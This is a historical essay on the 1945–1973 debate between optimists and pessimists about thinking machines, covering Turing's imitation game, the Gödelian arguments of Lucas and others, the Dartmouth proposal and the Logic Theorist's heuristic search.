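# Optimists and pessimists about thinking machines, 1945 to 1973: their forecasts, their shared errors and the effect on later expectations of AI

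## The question the first computers raised

Electronic computers came into use in the second half of the 1940s, and people began arguing almost immediately about whether such a machine could think. Some scientists and philosophers held that no machine ever could. Others, including several founders of the field named artificial intelligence (AI) in the 1950s, expected a machine with the general intelligence of a person within a generation. No such machine appeared in that time, and the failure still affects how people judge new forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), for example, studied past AI predictions for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American funder, partly because he had encountered the view that researchers in a field with such a history of hype are probably overestimating it again.

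The people in this dispute wrote of "thinking" or "intelligent" machines. Most of them had in mind what was later called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. The optimists expected such a machine within about a generation, while the pessimists held that no machine could ever think or match human intelligence. Many people held neither view.

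### What the machines did

The word "computer" originally meant a person who did calculations for a living. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing still explained the new machines by comparing them with human computers. A human computer follows fixed rules from a book, has no authority to depart from them, and does the sums on paper. The machine has corresponding parts: a store that holds both the figures and the rules, an executive unit that carries out single operations such as multiplication, and a control that ensures the instructions are carried out in the right order.

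A typical instruction was a string of ten digits that made the machine add the number in one position of the store to the number in another and put the result back. A more important kind made the machine check a certain position and, if it found a zero there, jump to a different place in the program. With such instructions a machine could repeat steps until some condition held, and its own results could determine what it did next. The computer at Manchester, which Turing used as his example, could store about 165,000 binary digits, or some 20 kilobytes.

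Computers calculated quickly but were slow to use. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) asked readers to imagine directing a battle this way. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate, and the commander gets a 20-foot sheet of paper full of numbers, which only suggests a tactic for further simulation. Businesses still bought computers. American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, according to Hong (2004) in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*. Halacy's *Computers*, a popular book of the early 1960s, describes them running production lines and railroads, predicting the weather and working out statistics for insurance companies. The abstract of RAND's *What have computers to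 do with management?* (1959) covers similar routine clerical and engineering work, but it also lists "problems requiring discovery and synthesis" among the work that automation was reaching.

The press, understandably, called these machines "giant brains". They calculated and followed written rules, which had been human work, and their store resembled a memory. They were also electrical, like the nervous system, and people often attached importance to that. Turing thought this was a superstition. He reasoned that electricity could not be what mattered, because all digital computers are in a sense equivalent and Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century Cambridge mathematician, had planned one made of wheels and cards.

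Many computer builders disliked comparisons with brains and answered that their machines only did arithmetic, very fast. Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute, later admitted that he had been one of them. The answer fairly described what customers were paying for, but not what a computer might do with a different program. The digits in a computer's store can represent instructions, chess positions or letters of the alphabet as well as quantities, and the machine will manipulate them by whatever rules a programmer can write down.

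### Turing's game

Turing published his paper in the philosophical quarterly *Mind* in October 1950. It opens with the question "Can machines think?" He argued that answering it would require defining "machine" and "think", and that if their meaning depends on how people commonly use them, the question would have to be settled by an opinion poll. He found this absurd, so before the first paragraph ended he replaced the question with one about performance in a game.

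In the game's first version, a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which by asking questions. They answer by teleprinter so that the interrogator can't hear their voices. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. Asked about the length of his hair, he may say that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth, though insisting that she is the woman does little good because the man can type the same words. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing's new question is whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before. Later in the paper, he has a man play the woman's part. The version that most people now know as the Turing test leaves out the guessing about men and women. A questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and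 a machine and tries to tell which is the machine.

The philosopher Jack Copeland notes in *The Essential Turing* (2004) that Turing described a restricted form of the test at the end of an earlier paper, "Intelligent Machinery".

Turing saw two advantages in replacing the original question with the game. The game draws a fairly sharp line between a person's physical and intellectual abilities, so the interrogator can't penalise a machine for lacking skin or a voice. Typed questions can also cover almost any subject. In his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34957 and 70764, and a move in a chess ending. The witness declines to write the sonnet, saying it never could write poetry. It takes about 30 seconds to give the sum as 105621, which is 100 too low, a mistake that could help a machine pass for a person.

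Turing also conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but do it so differently from a person that it would lose the game. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because he is slow and makes mistakes in arithmetic, yet nobody would conclude that he could not think. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did learn to play well. So even if the test is fair enough for a pass to count as evidence of thinking, failing it is not much evidence that a machine cannot think.

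Turing admitted only digital computers to the game, but argued that this excluded less than it seemed to. Digital computers belong to a wider class that he called discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another, like a wheel that clicks round through three positions. A table can list such a machine's next state for every combination of present state and input, and a digital computer can use that table to work out what the machine would do. With enough storage and speed, the computer can therefore mimic the machine so well that an interrogator could not tell them apart. In this sense a digital computer is universal, and there is no need to build a new machine for each task. Turing's final question was therefore whether one digital computer could play the game satisfactorily if it had an adequate store, sufficient speed and an appropriate program.

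Turing asked "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well", and said explicitly that he did not mean the computers of 1950. He believed there were, answered a series of objections, and made a forecast for the end of the century.

### Possibility, method and date

A reader could accept every step of this argument and still think that nobody had any idea how to write "an appropriate program". Writing it turned out to be most of the difficulty. Turing asked whether a machine of this kind could ever think. Whether researchers' existing methods would produce one, and when it would come, are separate questions. Only a "no" to Turing's question settles the other two. Someone who answers "yes" may believe the current methods are good but still need decades of work or far larger computers, or may distrust those methods and expect a better one next year.

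In practice people moved from one question to another, sometimes within a single exchange. In the spring of 1961 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held a series of lectures on computers, later published as *Computers and the world of the future* (Greenberger, 1962). At the lectures Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, offered a bet that the IBM 704, a computer already in use, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Minsky had made a claim about what was possible and Pierce wanted a date, so neither had refuted the other.

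The grid sets out how six people of the period answered, going by passages that Muehlhauser collected.

| Who | Possible at all? | By the methods at hand? | When? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mortimer Taube, librarian (1961) | No | No | Never |
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer (1957) | Yes | Yes: machines that think already exist | In "a visible future" |
| I. J. Good, mathematician (1962) | Yes | Doubtful | About 1978 |
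| J. C. R. Licklider, psychologist (1960) | Yes, by implication | Not yet: people and computers should work as partners meanwhile | Perhaps about 1980, perhaps in 500 years |
| Claude Shannon, founder of information theory (1961 and 1963) | In principle, if the brain is a machine | Probably not: it may take a different type of computer | A long way off, if ever |
| Hubert Dreyfus, philosopher (1965) | Not ruled out | No | No date |

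Good seems to have doubted the methods of his day, though he never wrote that they would fail and he expected success within 16 years. He wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A lizard cannot play draughts, and researchers at the time took some pride in programs that learned to play it. Licklider's date comes from an Air Force study group, which estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. He took that to leave about 15 years for a partnership of people and computers, but added that it might be 10 or 500.

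The entry for Dreyfus is the most open to dispute. He often sounded pessimistic, writing that some task was impossible for a "digital computer". Muehlhauser, who went back to the 1965 report, found that Dreyfus elsewhere made clear he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the time. On that reading, he belongs with Shannon among the critics of method, who argued that existing techniques would not lead to general intelligence, whether or not other techniques eventually could. Classifying writers only as for or against thinking machines would put him with Taube, though the two shared little beyond a low opinion of current programs.

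### How contemporaries sorted each other

Armer asked roughly that question. He called people who believed that machines could think "positivists" (a label unrelated to the school of philosophy) and those who denied it "negativists". These labels sort people only by whether they thought it was possible, which separates surprisingly few people within a research community. Five of the six people in the grid were positivists, or at least not negativists, but their answers on timing ranged from about 1978 to a long way off, if ever, and they disagreed about nearly everything a funder would have wanted to know.

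In the MIT discussion of 1961, Shannon described a chart drawn by his friend Edward Moore, a mathematician. Moore had placed many of the scientists who worked with computers on it according to how far they believed that the machines were like the human brain or could be said to think. Those on the far right saw a computer as a glorified slide rule, while those on the far left felt that computers were already doing something close to thinking. Moore had put Shannon "a little left of center", and Shannon judged Pierce's position to be close to the middle and very sound.

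The chart is good evidence that computer scientists held a range of opinions and that the best-known optimists did not speak for all of them. It can't show how many people held each position. Shannon gave positions only for himself and Pierce, and Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy. Its single scale also combines a person's opinion of present machines with their expectations of later ones. Shannon recognized this and attributed many of the differences along the spectrum to a failure to distinguish between computers as working tools, computers in experiments with learning and AI programs, and computers as people imagined them a generation or more ahead. Two people could therefore disagree and both be right if one was thinking of working tools and the other of future computers.

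### Dates, 1945 to 1973

The 1945 entry follows Greenberger's *The Computers of Tomorrow* (1964), and the 1958 entry follows Hong. The other events, apart from Turing's paper, come from Muehlhauser.

- 1945: Vannevar Bush predicts in the July *Atlantic* that future "arithmetical machines" will be electrical, versatile and very fast.
- 1950: Turing proposes his test in *Mind*.
- 1956: Early AI researchers, Shannon among them, meet at Dartmouth College.
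- 1957: Simon predicts that a computer will be the world's chess champion within ten years.
- 1958: Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron appears, a machine modelled on a network of nerve cells.
- 1961: Taube publishes one of the earliest critiques of AI.
- 1965: Dreyfus attacks the field in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a report for RAND.
- 1966: An American advisory committee sees no useful machine translation of scientific text in immediate prospect, and government money for it stops.
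- 1969: Minsky and Seymour Papert prove limits on what simple neural networks can do.
- 1970: *Life* magazine quotes Minsky as promising human-level intelligence in three to eight years, and he denies having said it.
- 1973: James Lighthill reports on AI to the British government, which then ends its support at all but two universities.

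## The case that machines could never think

By the end of 1949, Turing, then at the University of Manchester, had encountered most of the arguments that a machine could never think. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) traces much of his 1950 paper to his disputes with the physicist Douglas Hartree, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi.

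The pessimists' claims differ in what would count as evidence against them. One good sonnet by a machine would disprove the claim that no machine will ever write one, but no sonnet, however good, could disprove the claim that a machine feels nothing while writing. Pessimists often moved between these two kinds of claim, sometimes within a sentence.

### A machine does only what people tell it

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published her translation of a French paper on Babbage's planned Analytical Engine, with her own notes. In a sentence that Bell quotes in *The Argument*, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate any thing". She said it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

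A century later, computer builders made much the same point against talk of giant brains. Hartree wrote to the *Times* in November 1946 that the new machines could do only what their operators instructed them to do. In a 1949 book he quoted Lovelace in support, apparently the first twentieth-century computer pioneer to acknowledge her work. According to Gonçalves's *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, Hartree's dispute with Turing over the nature of digital computers lasted until 1951.

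Hartree was not quite a pessimist, because after quoting Lovelace he added that her remark did not rule out electronic equipment that would "think for itself" or learn. He called the possibility a stimulating and exciting question, but doubted that the machines of the time could do this. Turing quoted the passage and agreed with it. He then pointed out that Babbage's engine was universal, so if any discrete-state machine can learn, the engine could have done so with enough storage and speed, whether or not Lovelace had reason to think so.

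Turing had to answer a stronger objection, that no machine can ever do anything new. He asked who could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown from a seed planted by their teachers. He also reported that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been hasty in calculating what they would do. A critic might credit the surprise to a creative act of Turing's rather than to the machine, but the same would be true of a surprise that came from a book or another person. He thought the objection rested on a mistaken assumption, to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. A programmer, for example, can know every instruction in a program without knowing what it will print.

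Turing's other reply concerned learning. He suggested writing a fairly simple program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it, partly with reward and punishment signals that would make its recent behaviour more or less likely to recur. The teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine. Turing argued that a machine governed by fixed rules could still learn, because learning would change only lesser, temporary rules, which he compared with laws made under the United States Constitution. He reported teaching one such machine a few things, but by a method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. His reply therefore described a possibility that had very little experimental support in 1950.

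Armer answered that nobody had shown the limit of what a machine can be told to do. If a programmer can tell a machine to learn from its mistakes, or to look for a proof that no one has found, the machine is still doing what it is told when it succeeds. Lovelace's wording allows for this, since what "we know how to order" depends on our knowledge, which grows.

The claim that a machine follows its program, taken literally, rules nothing out, because it would also be true of a machine that won Turing's game every time. It does rule something out if it means that a machine cannot be original. Max Newman, a mathematician and Turing's colleague at Manchester, proposed a test of this at a discussion in October 1949. Notes of the discussion survive as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, by Turing and others. Newman thought that logic could not settle whether a machine can do anything "radically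 new", and that the question should be worked on experimentally. For him, the interesting question was whether a machine could have produced Kurt Gödel's original paper on the limits of proof.

### A sonnet written from felt emotion

Jefferson gave his lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons in London on 9 June 1949, and the *British Medical Journal* printed it later that month as *The mind of mechanical man* (Jefferson, 1949). He would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by chance, and know that it had written it. He said no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. It could at most signal such feelings artificially, which he dismissed as "an easy contrivance".

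People usually quote only Jefferson's remark about the sonnet, but he also had biological reasons. In passages that Gonçalves reproduces, he treated intelligence as emerging from an animal nervous system and pointed to the odd behaviour that sex hormones produce. He imagined a mechanical tortoise, like those built by the neurophysiologist Grey Walter, that avoided cold and bright light and was frightened by loud noises. He thought a credulous audience might accept it as a tortoise, but another tortoise would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate".

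He also argued that the nerve impulse is partly chemical and depends on continuous quantities, whereas a digital computer works in separate steps. Turing replied that this difference need not show in the machine's answers. A differential analyser, which calculates with continuous quantities, might give a slightly inaccurate value for π. A digital computer could not predict that value exactly, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

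Turing first answered the demand for a sonnet with a joke, telling the *Times* that the comparison was a little unfair because a sonnet by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine. In his 1950 paper he replied seriously that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking, then the only way to be sure another person thinks is to be that person. This is solipsism, the view that one can be certain only of one's own mind. Turing allowed that it may be the most logical view, but said that people usually observe "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

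Turing did not believe that Jefferson was a solipsist, and he suggested testing a machine with an oral examination, which examiners already use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined one for a machine whose sonnet opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing thought that if a machine could keep answering this well, Jefferson would stop calling it an easy contrivance.

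This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty about a machine's feelings, but a weaker one to someone who argues from likeness. People cannot inspect one another's feelings either, but they know that they have the same kind of body, with the same nerves and hormones, and a machine that types suitable words has none of these. Jefferson had given this biological reason for treating the two cases differently. Wolfe Mays, a philosopher who took part in the Manchester discussions, argued similarly in *Can Machines Think* (Mays, 1952). He wrote that if a machine repeated "I feel toothache", people would not give the words the meaning they have from a person, and might suppose that there was a gramophone record inside.

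Jefferson had asked that a machine write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Anyone could judge the sonnet, or the machine's answers in the oral examination, but no one could observe whether thoughts and emotions had caused them, and on Mays's account nothing the machine typed would count as evidence that they had. At the October meeting, the philosopher Dorothy Emmet said that the vital difference seemed to be that a machine is not conscious. She may have been right, and Turing himself granted that there is a mystery about consciousness. But no performance could refute her claim, so it does not help predict what machines will fail to do, and someone could accept it and still expect AGI within ten years.

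Jefferson described his lecture as "a protest against jumping to conclusions" in a 1960 postscript, quoted in Garrison, Morton and Norman's *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*. He remembered Turing as passionately convinced that computers had all but solved the problem of mind and brain. In his paper, however, Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and defended publishing it as a conjecture that might suggest useful research.

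### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The two arguments so far rest on intuitions about machines, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 seemed to offer the pessimists a proof. The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of starting assumptions, or axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them, all so definite that a machine could check every step. A system is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its denial. Gödel proved that in any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic, some statements of arithmetic can be neither proved nor disproved.

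Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system, a statement G that amounts to "This statement has no proof in this system". If the system proved G, it could also check that proof and so prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, which means that G is true. His second theorem, which follows from the first, is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

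Polanyi used Gödel's theorem against thinking machines at the Manchester meeting in 1949. Newman replied that Gödel's unprovable statements come from a definite rule, so a machine could produce them too. Turing had proved a related result, that any given computer, even with unlimited storage, will answer some yes-or-no questions wrongly or never answer them. In 1950 he objected that people had merely stated, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. He also thought that catching out one machine was a small victory, because there would be other machines left unbeaten, and some might be cleverer.

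The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that this missed the point. The argument of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine has a finite number of parts. It can therefore perform only a finite number of types of operation, and it starts from a finite number of built-in assumptions.
2. With enough time and paper, someone could write out the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules. The statements that the machine can produce as true are then the theorems of a formal system.
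3. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, its system has a statement G, which the machine cannot produce as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not an adequate model of that person's mind.
6. This holds for any machine that anyone cares to specify, so no machine is an adequate model of a mind.

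Lucas claimed only that minds and machines could not be the same, not that minds were superior, and he agreed that G was a rather trivial thing to fail on. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist, who believes that the mind is a machine, moves first by naming one. Lucas then finds its G. If the mechanist adds G as a new axiom, the result is a different machine with a different G. A machine that adds such statements automatically and endlessly still works by some rule, so it too has its own G. This deals with Newman's reply, and also with Turing's point about cleverer machines, since the mechanist has to name a single machine that equals a mind and stand by it.

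Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, recalled that he had written in the wake of Turing's paper. Turing's theorem was easier to prove and applied directly to computers, but Lucas chose Gödel's because it gave him "something more". This was step 4, a statement that people can supposedly see to be true, and most of his critics attacked that step.

Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true. A machine that can do enough arithmetic can prove the same conditional about itself. It cannot prove that it is consistent, and it is far from clear that a person can prove this either. The logician Hartley Rogers had pressed this objection before Lucas published. Lucas conceded that there is no absolute proof, and that we can only examine the machine and see whether it appears consistent. His own example shows how unreliable this is, since the naive theory of sets,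 deeply embedded in common-sense thinking, turned out to contain contradictions. Examining a machine as complicated as a brain in this way would be hopeless. Lucas's final answer was that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency on informal grounds, and must assume it if thought is to be possible at all. That may be so, but it only allows the mind to assume that G is true, which is a much weaker claim than that the mind can see that G is true.

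Hilary Putnam, a philosopher then at Princeton, suggested to Lucas that human beings are inconsistent machines. In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove everything, including its own Gödel sentence, G, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions, and that people withdraw them when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything.

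But machines might also withdraw mistakes. At the Manchester meeting, Turing had described a machine that, on reaching a contradiction, goes back to examine what led to it. When Jefferson asked whether human beings did this, Turing replied that mathematicians did. Lucas held that a self-correcting machine would still be subject to Gödel's results. In his own footnote, he gave the condition that, in effect, some program could list all the statements the machine accepts. A machine that keeps adopting and withdrawing statements need not meet that condition, because there may be no stage at which any program can determine which statements will survive.

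Step 2 also has a difficulty, because Lucas treats a machine as if it were all the statements that follow from its axioms. A running program has drawn only some of those consequences, and it may print statements that it has not deduced from anything. In 1950 Turing had distinguished errors of functioning, when a part breaks, from errors of conclusion, when a working machine produces a false statement. A machine in perfect order might type "0 = 1" repeatedly, or generalize wrongly from experience. Its circuits obey exact rules, but it doesn't follow that its assertions are the theorems of a consistent arithmetic. If a computer simulated a mathematician's brain, including hunches and slips, the formal system of step 2 would describe the simulation's circuits rather than list the simulated mathematician's beliefs.

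Two replies appeared in the journal *Philosophy* the following year. In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), C. H. Whiteley did not defend mechanism, but did not believe that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" could settle the issue. F. H. George, in a note with the same title (1962), wrote of a "basic defect" in the argument. A well-known retort applies the argument to Lucas himself, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, so it is true, and everyone else can see that it is, but nobody concludes from this that other people have a kind of mind that Lucas lacked.

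*The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that if Lucas was right, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a person, even in principle. Yet his argument rules out little that anyone could observe. He accepted that engineers could simulate any single piece of mind-like behaviour, though never all of it, and that machines would outdo people at many things. An interrogator would need a complete description of the machine to ask the Gödel question, which Lucas held it could not answer correctly, and if the program were sizeable, a human witness could not answer it either. Lucas even allowed that a sufficiently complicated construction of valves and relays might begin to have a mind of its own and answer the question correctly. He would then no longer call it a machine, so no computer, however impressive,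 could have counted against him.

Taube, the librarian who answered "never" in the grid above, also relied on Gödel's theorem in his 1961 book. He took the theorem to show that no one can reduce all of mathematics to formal rules, and inferred that a machine, which can only follow such rules, will never do what a mathematician does. Reviewers rejected this use of the theorem. The theorem limits each formal system but by itself implies nothing about mathematicians. Taube also needed the premise that mathematicians escape any such limit. Turing had found people stating this premise without proof, and Lucas, unlike Taube, tried to argue for it.

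### Rules that nobody can write down

Polanyi had another argument, which did not depend on Gödel. He said at the 1949 meeting that a machine can be fully specified, while a mind cannot. Turing answered that the mind only seems unspecifiable because nobody has specified it yet. He later gave the example of a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one. If an observer cannot work out the rules of such a simple program, failure to find the rules that govern a person's behavior is poor evidence that there are none.

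Turing's 1950 paper contains a more careful version of this argument. People can't write down rules of conduct for every situation. A driver who knows to stop at red and go at green may still not know what to do when a faulty signal shows both. Turing agreed, but distinguished rules of conduct, which a person consciously follows, from laws of nature that govern how the body behaves. A person might lack a complete set of rules and still be subject to such laws. He added that no amount of searching could establish that these laws do not exist.

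Polanyi's argument therefore does not identify anything definite that machines can never do, but it was more useful as advice about evidence. He dismissed chess as a demonstration of machine intelligence because its rules can be specified completely. Gonçalves thinks this helps explain why Turing, who had favoured chess since 1946, chose conversation for his test. Dreyfus later based a critique of method on a similar point, without adopting Polanyi's conclusion about all machines.

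### Arguments from what machines had not done

Armer's list of the negativists' arguments included the claim that a machine does only what it is told, and also arguments that set a standard for the machine to meet. One man would wait until a machine had proved Fermat's last theorem, which states that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to a third cube, and that the same is true of every higher power. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it for three centuries and did not succeed until the 1990s, so by that standard no person alive when Armer wrote could think. This demand improves on Jefferson's because everyone would know when a machine had met it, but it is only a condition for changing one's mind and gives no reason why a machine should fail. Armer thought intelligence had many dimensions, and on that view failure at one such task reveals little about the rest. Other negativists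 pointed to how bulky a brain built from vacuum tubes would be, an engineering problem that better components could solve.

Turing had met many of these arguments in the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X might be being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, learning from experience or enjoying strawberries and cream. He noticed that people seldom gave any support for such statements, and suspected that they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one purpose and useless for any other. He compared this to English children deciding that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. Many of the limitations reflected small storage, since machines that could store even a thousand digits had been very rare until shortly before he wrote.

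The pessimists' most testable claims were that a machine would never do X, where X is something people can watch a machine do, such as learning from experience. But Turing observed that describing a method by which a machine might do X rarely made much impression, because listeners felt that any mechanical method must be "really rather base". People who reason this way are no longer making a prediction about X, since they would dismiss anything a machine did as merely mechanical.

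Definitions could have the same effect. Mays cited a dictionary on the meaning of "machine", and the entry that Gonçalves reproduces contrasts machines with beings that have life, consciousness and will. It also applies the word to a person who acts from habit "without intelligence". By that definition, "thinking machine" is a contradiction in terms, but the definition describes English usage around 1950 and doesn't limit what engineers could build.

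Turing thought that two groups of objectors would not be interested in any test: those who held that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, and those who found the consequences of thinking machines too dreadful. He told the first group that they were restricting God's power, since an omnipotent God could give a soul to an elephant. He offered the second consolation instead of an argument. People did express such fears. In June 1949 a Catholic priest wrote to the *Times*, and the *British Medical Journal* ran an editorial beside Jefferson's lecture. Both the letter and the editorial mentioned *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's novel about a revolt of the machines, and urged scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's research.

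Turing conceded more to the objection from telepathy than to any other. He believed that the statistical evidence for it was overwhelming, which few scientists would now accept, and he worried that telepathy might be especially relevant to thinking. In his example, an interrogator asks each player to name the suit of a hidden card. A telepathic man gets 130 right out of 400, while the computer, guessing at random, gets about 104, so the interrogator can tell which is which. To prevent this, Turing proposed putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room".

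## The case that thinking machines would arrive within a generation

The optimists expected a thinking machine soon, partly because a computer can imitate any process that someone can describe exactly, and they believed the brain worked by such a process. By the late 1950s they could also point to a few programs that did things people had assumed required intelligence.

### Describing thought instead of the brain

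The claim about imitation rests on Turing's point that a digital computer is universal, so it can simulate the brain if the brain is a machine. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) also started from the computer's universality.

Shannon, who signed the proposal, still accepted this at the MIT lectures in 1961, but he attached two conditions, which Muehlhauser quotes. A machine usually runs much more slowly when it imitates another. More importantly, somebody has to describe the original exactly and in full. Nobody could describe the brain this way, because nobody knew its circuitry in detail or even how its individual components worked.

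Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had a way round this in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958). They tried to describe the steps of thought, such as fetching an expression from memory or comparing it with another, rather than the brain's circuits. A program is a definite arrangement of such steps. If people and computers solve a problem by the same steps, one program describes both, even though nerve cells have little in common with relays. On this view, a researcher could meet Shannon's second condition without knowing any neurology.

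Almost twenty years later, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) named the assumption behind this work the physical symbol system hypothesis. A physical symbol system stores patterns that can stand for things, combines them into expressions, and has processes that create, change and copy those expressions. They proposed that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They noted that the hypothesis goes far beyond the argument from universality, because it specifies what kind of system an intelligent machine must be, and they accepted that it could be false. In *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his colleague, Simon (1997) wrote that something like the hypothesis had been part of Newell's research from the beginning.

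### The Dartmouth proposal

The proposal of 31 August 1955 gave the new field its name and its first plan. John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, wrote it with Minsky, Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. They wanted ten people to spend two months at the college in the summer of 1956 studying "artificial intelligence".

The study would start from the conjecture that every aspect of learning, and any other feature of intelligence, "can in principle be so precisely described" that a machine could be made to simulate it. The group would try to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems that only people could then handle, and improve themselves. The four thought that a carefully selected group could make "a significant advance" on one or more of these problems in a summer.

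This was optimistic, but it didn't forecast a thinking machine by the autumn of 1956 or any other date. McCarthy and colleagues also admitted that their ideas were undeveloped. They speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules, but added that nobody had formulated the idea very precisely or worked out examples. They said that work on networks of artificial nerve cells needed more theory, and they called their suggestion that creative thinking is competent thinking plus some guided randomness "clearly incomplete".

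The four conceded in the proposal that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was that nobody could write programs that took full advantage of the machines already available. If they were right, progress depended mainly on ideas, and a few good ones might bring it quickly. This view helps explain the short forecasts that followed.

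Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged the proposal "wildly inaccurate" but thought it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. Few people were better qualified than its proposers to predict what a summer's work might achieve. Rochester had helped design one of IBM's large computers and had worked on getting machines to do tasks that previously only people could do. Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in a network of nerve cells.

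### How the Logic Theorist found proofs

By the time of the Dartmouth meeting, Newell, Shaw and Simon had a program of the kind the proposal called for. Newell and Shaw worked for RAND, where they had used a punched-card calculator to print simulated radar maps. From this they learned that a computer could arrange symbols as well as do arithmetic. In the autumn of 1954 Newell heard Oliver Selfridge, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratories, describe a running program that learned to recognize letters, and he decided to spend his career on such systems.

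He began with a chess program, but the computers of the time had too little memory for it. He then turned to geometry and later to logic, working with Shaw and with Simon, who taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. According to Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), the three chose logic partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. Simon worked through their program, the Logic Theorist, by hand on 15 December 1955, and it produced its first proof on a RAND computer on 9 August 1956.

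*Principia* sets out a formal system of axioms and fixed rules. One rule lets the reasoner replace a letter with any expression, as long as the replacement is the same throughout. Another lets the reasoner derive "B" from "A" and "A implies B". Like the rules of chess, these rules determine which moves are legal but not which are good. A program could try every legal sequence until it reached the theorem, but Newell and colleagues estimated that their best method of this kind would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

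The Logic Theorist used heuristic search, which relies on rules of thumb to discard most possibilities without trying them. Its most important rule of thumb was to start with the theorem and work backwards. If the program had to prove B and already had a theorem of the form "A implies B", it only needed to prove A, which became the new problem. Similarly, if it had to prove "a implies c" and already had "a implies b", it only needed to prove "b implies c".

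Newell and colleagues illustrated this with the theorem "p implies p", where p stands for any statement. The program has in memory the axiom "(p or p) implies p" and the theorem "p implies (p or p)". It then makes these attempts, among others:

1. It looks for a stored theorem that it can turn into "p implies p" by substituting for the letters, and finds none that is similar enough.
2. It looks for a theorem of the form "A implies (p implies p)". It can construct one in which A is simply p, so it would now have to prove p. This is a dead end, because p may be any statement, including a false one.
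3. It takes the stored theorem "p implies (p or p)", which leaves it to prove "(p or p) implies p". This is the axiom, so the proof is complete.

The program also saved time by comparing rough descriptions of expressions, which included the number of different letters in each. It tried substitution only in theorems whose descriptions matched its current problem's, which were about a tenth of the list.

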